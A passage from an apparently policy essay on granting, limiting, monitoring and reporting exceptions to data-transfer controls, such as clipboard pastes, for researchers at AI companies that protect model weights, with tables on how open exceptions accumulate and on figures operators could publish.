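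| Scope | Outbound text from one desktop, up to 500 characters a paste and 5 KB a day |
| Expiry | After 14 days, or when the supplier fixes the fault, if that is sooner |
| Monitoring | The system logs every paste in full, and someone from another team reads the log each week |
| Renewal | A new request that explains how she used the permission and why she still needs it |

An exception's scope and expiry together limit how much data can leave within the rules. If the researcher used her full allowance every day for 14 days, 70 KB would leave, or about 23 pages of text, so the approvers should decide whether she needs all 14 days.

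Two people should approve the request, one responsible for the research and one for the protected material. Arenas and colleagues point out that data providers bear little of the lost productivity when rules are too strict, while researchers bear little of the risk when rules are too loose. For the same reasons, a team's lead is biased toward loose rules and a security officer toward strict ones. If they disagree, a referee from a different team with no stake in the project can help.

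When a clipboard exception expires, the system should turn off the permission automatically, because an administrator who is on holiday could miss a reminder to do it. The system should also end any open session, since some software may read its clipboard settings only when a session starts. Someone can then confirm that pasting fails.

Urgent problems need a faster route, because a researcher whose job crashes at two in the morning will probably photograph her screen if she can't get an exception quickly. One on-call approver could grant an exception for up to 24 hours, and a second person could review the decision the next working day.

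Recording refusals is just as important. If the company turns down 15 requests to send error messages to the same supplier, those 15 people still have broken jobs, and some of them may be retyping the messages. Repeated renewals also suggest that the standard rule is blocking necessary work. After the second renewal, the company should consider changing the rule or building a better tool, such as a program that removes layer names and sizes from error messages before they leave.

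Some requests, such as copying a full checkpoint to a laptop, should never be eligible for an exception. Under the SL5 draft, an approver also couldn't let one person run unsigned code on the AI accelerators, because the accelerators themselves block it.

### How exceptions accumulate

The number of open exceptions depends on how many the company grants and how long each one lasts:

*open exceptions = exceptions granted per month × average length in months*

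With 40 new exceptions a month and no expiry, 480 are open after a year. If each lasts 30 days, about 40 are open at any time. Renewals raise that number, as the next table shows for the same 40 new exceptions a month.

| Expiry rule | Open after a year |
|---|---|
| None | 480 |
| 90 days, no renewals | About 120 |
| 30 days, no renewals | About 40 |
| 30 days, half renewed each time | About 80 |
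| 30 days, nine in ten renewed each time | About 290 |

When nine in ten exceptions are renewed, the company still accumulates well over half as many as it would without expiry dates. By then it also has to process hundreds of renewals a month, which encourages approvers to stop reading them.

These totals are hard to interpret without the number of researchers. At a company with 200 researchers, 480 open exceptions would average 2.4 per person, and the standard rule would hardly describe how people work. Forty exceptions would cover at most one researcher in five. The kind of exception also matters, because a mapped drive on one desktop can leak more data than forty exceptions for small clipboard transfers.

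### Estimating workarounds

Workarounds don't appear in the register, so the company has to look for them. Checking 20 figures from presentations against the release log, as suggested earlier, can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. If all 20 are in the log, the share of unlogged figures could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If six figures in a random sample of 200 are missing from the log, the estimate is 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 6%.

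That method finds only workarounds that end up on a slide. The company can use an anonymous survey to ask about the rest, including retyping, photographs and code kept on laptops, but some people won't admit to them. It should report the two results separately, since adding them would count some people twice and miss others.

### What an operator should publish

Under SATRE's observability principle, operators should collect enough data to tell whether their controls do what they are meant to do, and can share it with auditors and data providers. The same principle asks them to collect no more than the people using the data need. A yearly table with these figures would be a reasonable start:

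| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Active researchers | Turns every other count into a rate |
| Changes to standard rules and tiers, with dates and reasons | Explains a fall in exceptions that comes from looser rules |
| Exceptions requested, granted and refused, by channel and direction | Shows which rules cause the most trouble |
| Exceptions open at the end of each month, and the share of researchers who have one | Shows whether the standard rule is still standard |
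| Median and longest duration, and the share renewed | Reveals temporary permissions that have become permanent |
| Median and longest wait for a decision | Shows how much reason people have to go round the process |
| Breaches involving an exception | Shows what the relaxation cost |
| Workarounds found, with the method and sample size | Distinguishes a low rate from a lack of checking |

Some operators already collect part of this. NHS England contacts users who trigger its paste alert, so it could count the alerts and how many had a good explanation. It also planned to let users download reports on accounts, logins, computing use and storage from the second half of 2026, though its list didn't include alerts or exceptions. Welpton wants operators to publish how long each stage of getting access should take and actually takes, and the same figures would be useful for exceptions.

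An AI company has more reason for secrecy than a health service. A thief could use a list of open exceptions to choose whose laptop to attack, so only the company's security staff and an outside auditor should see it. Publishing yearly totals is much less risky. A company that still considers them too sensitive could give the auditor the full table and publish only the share of researchers with an open exception.
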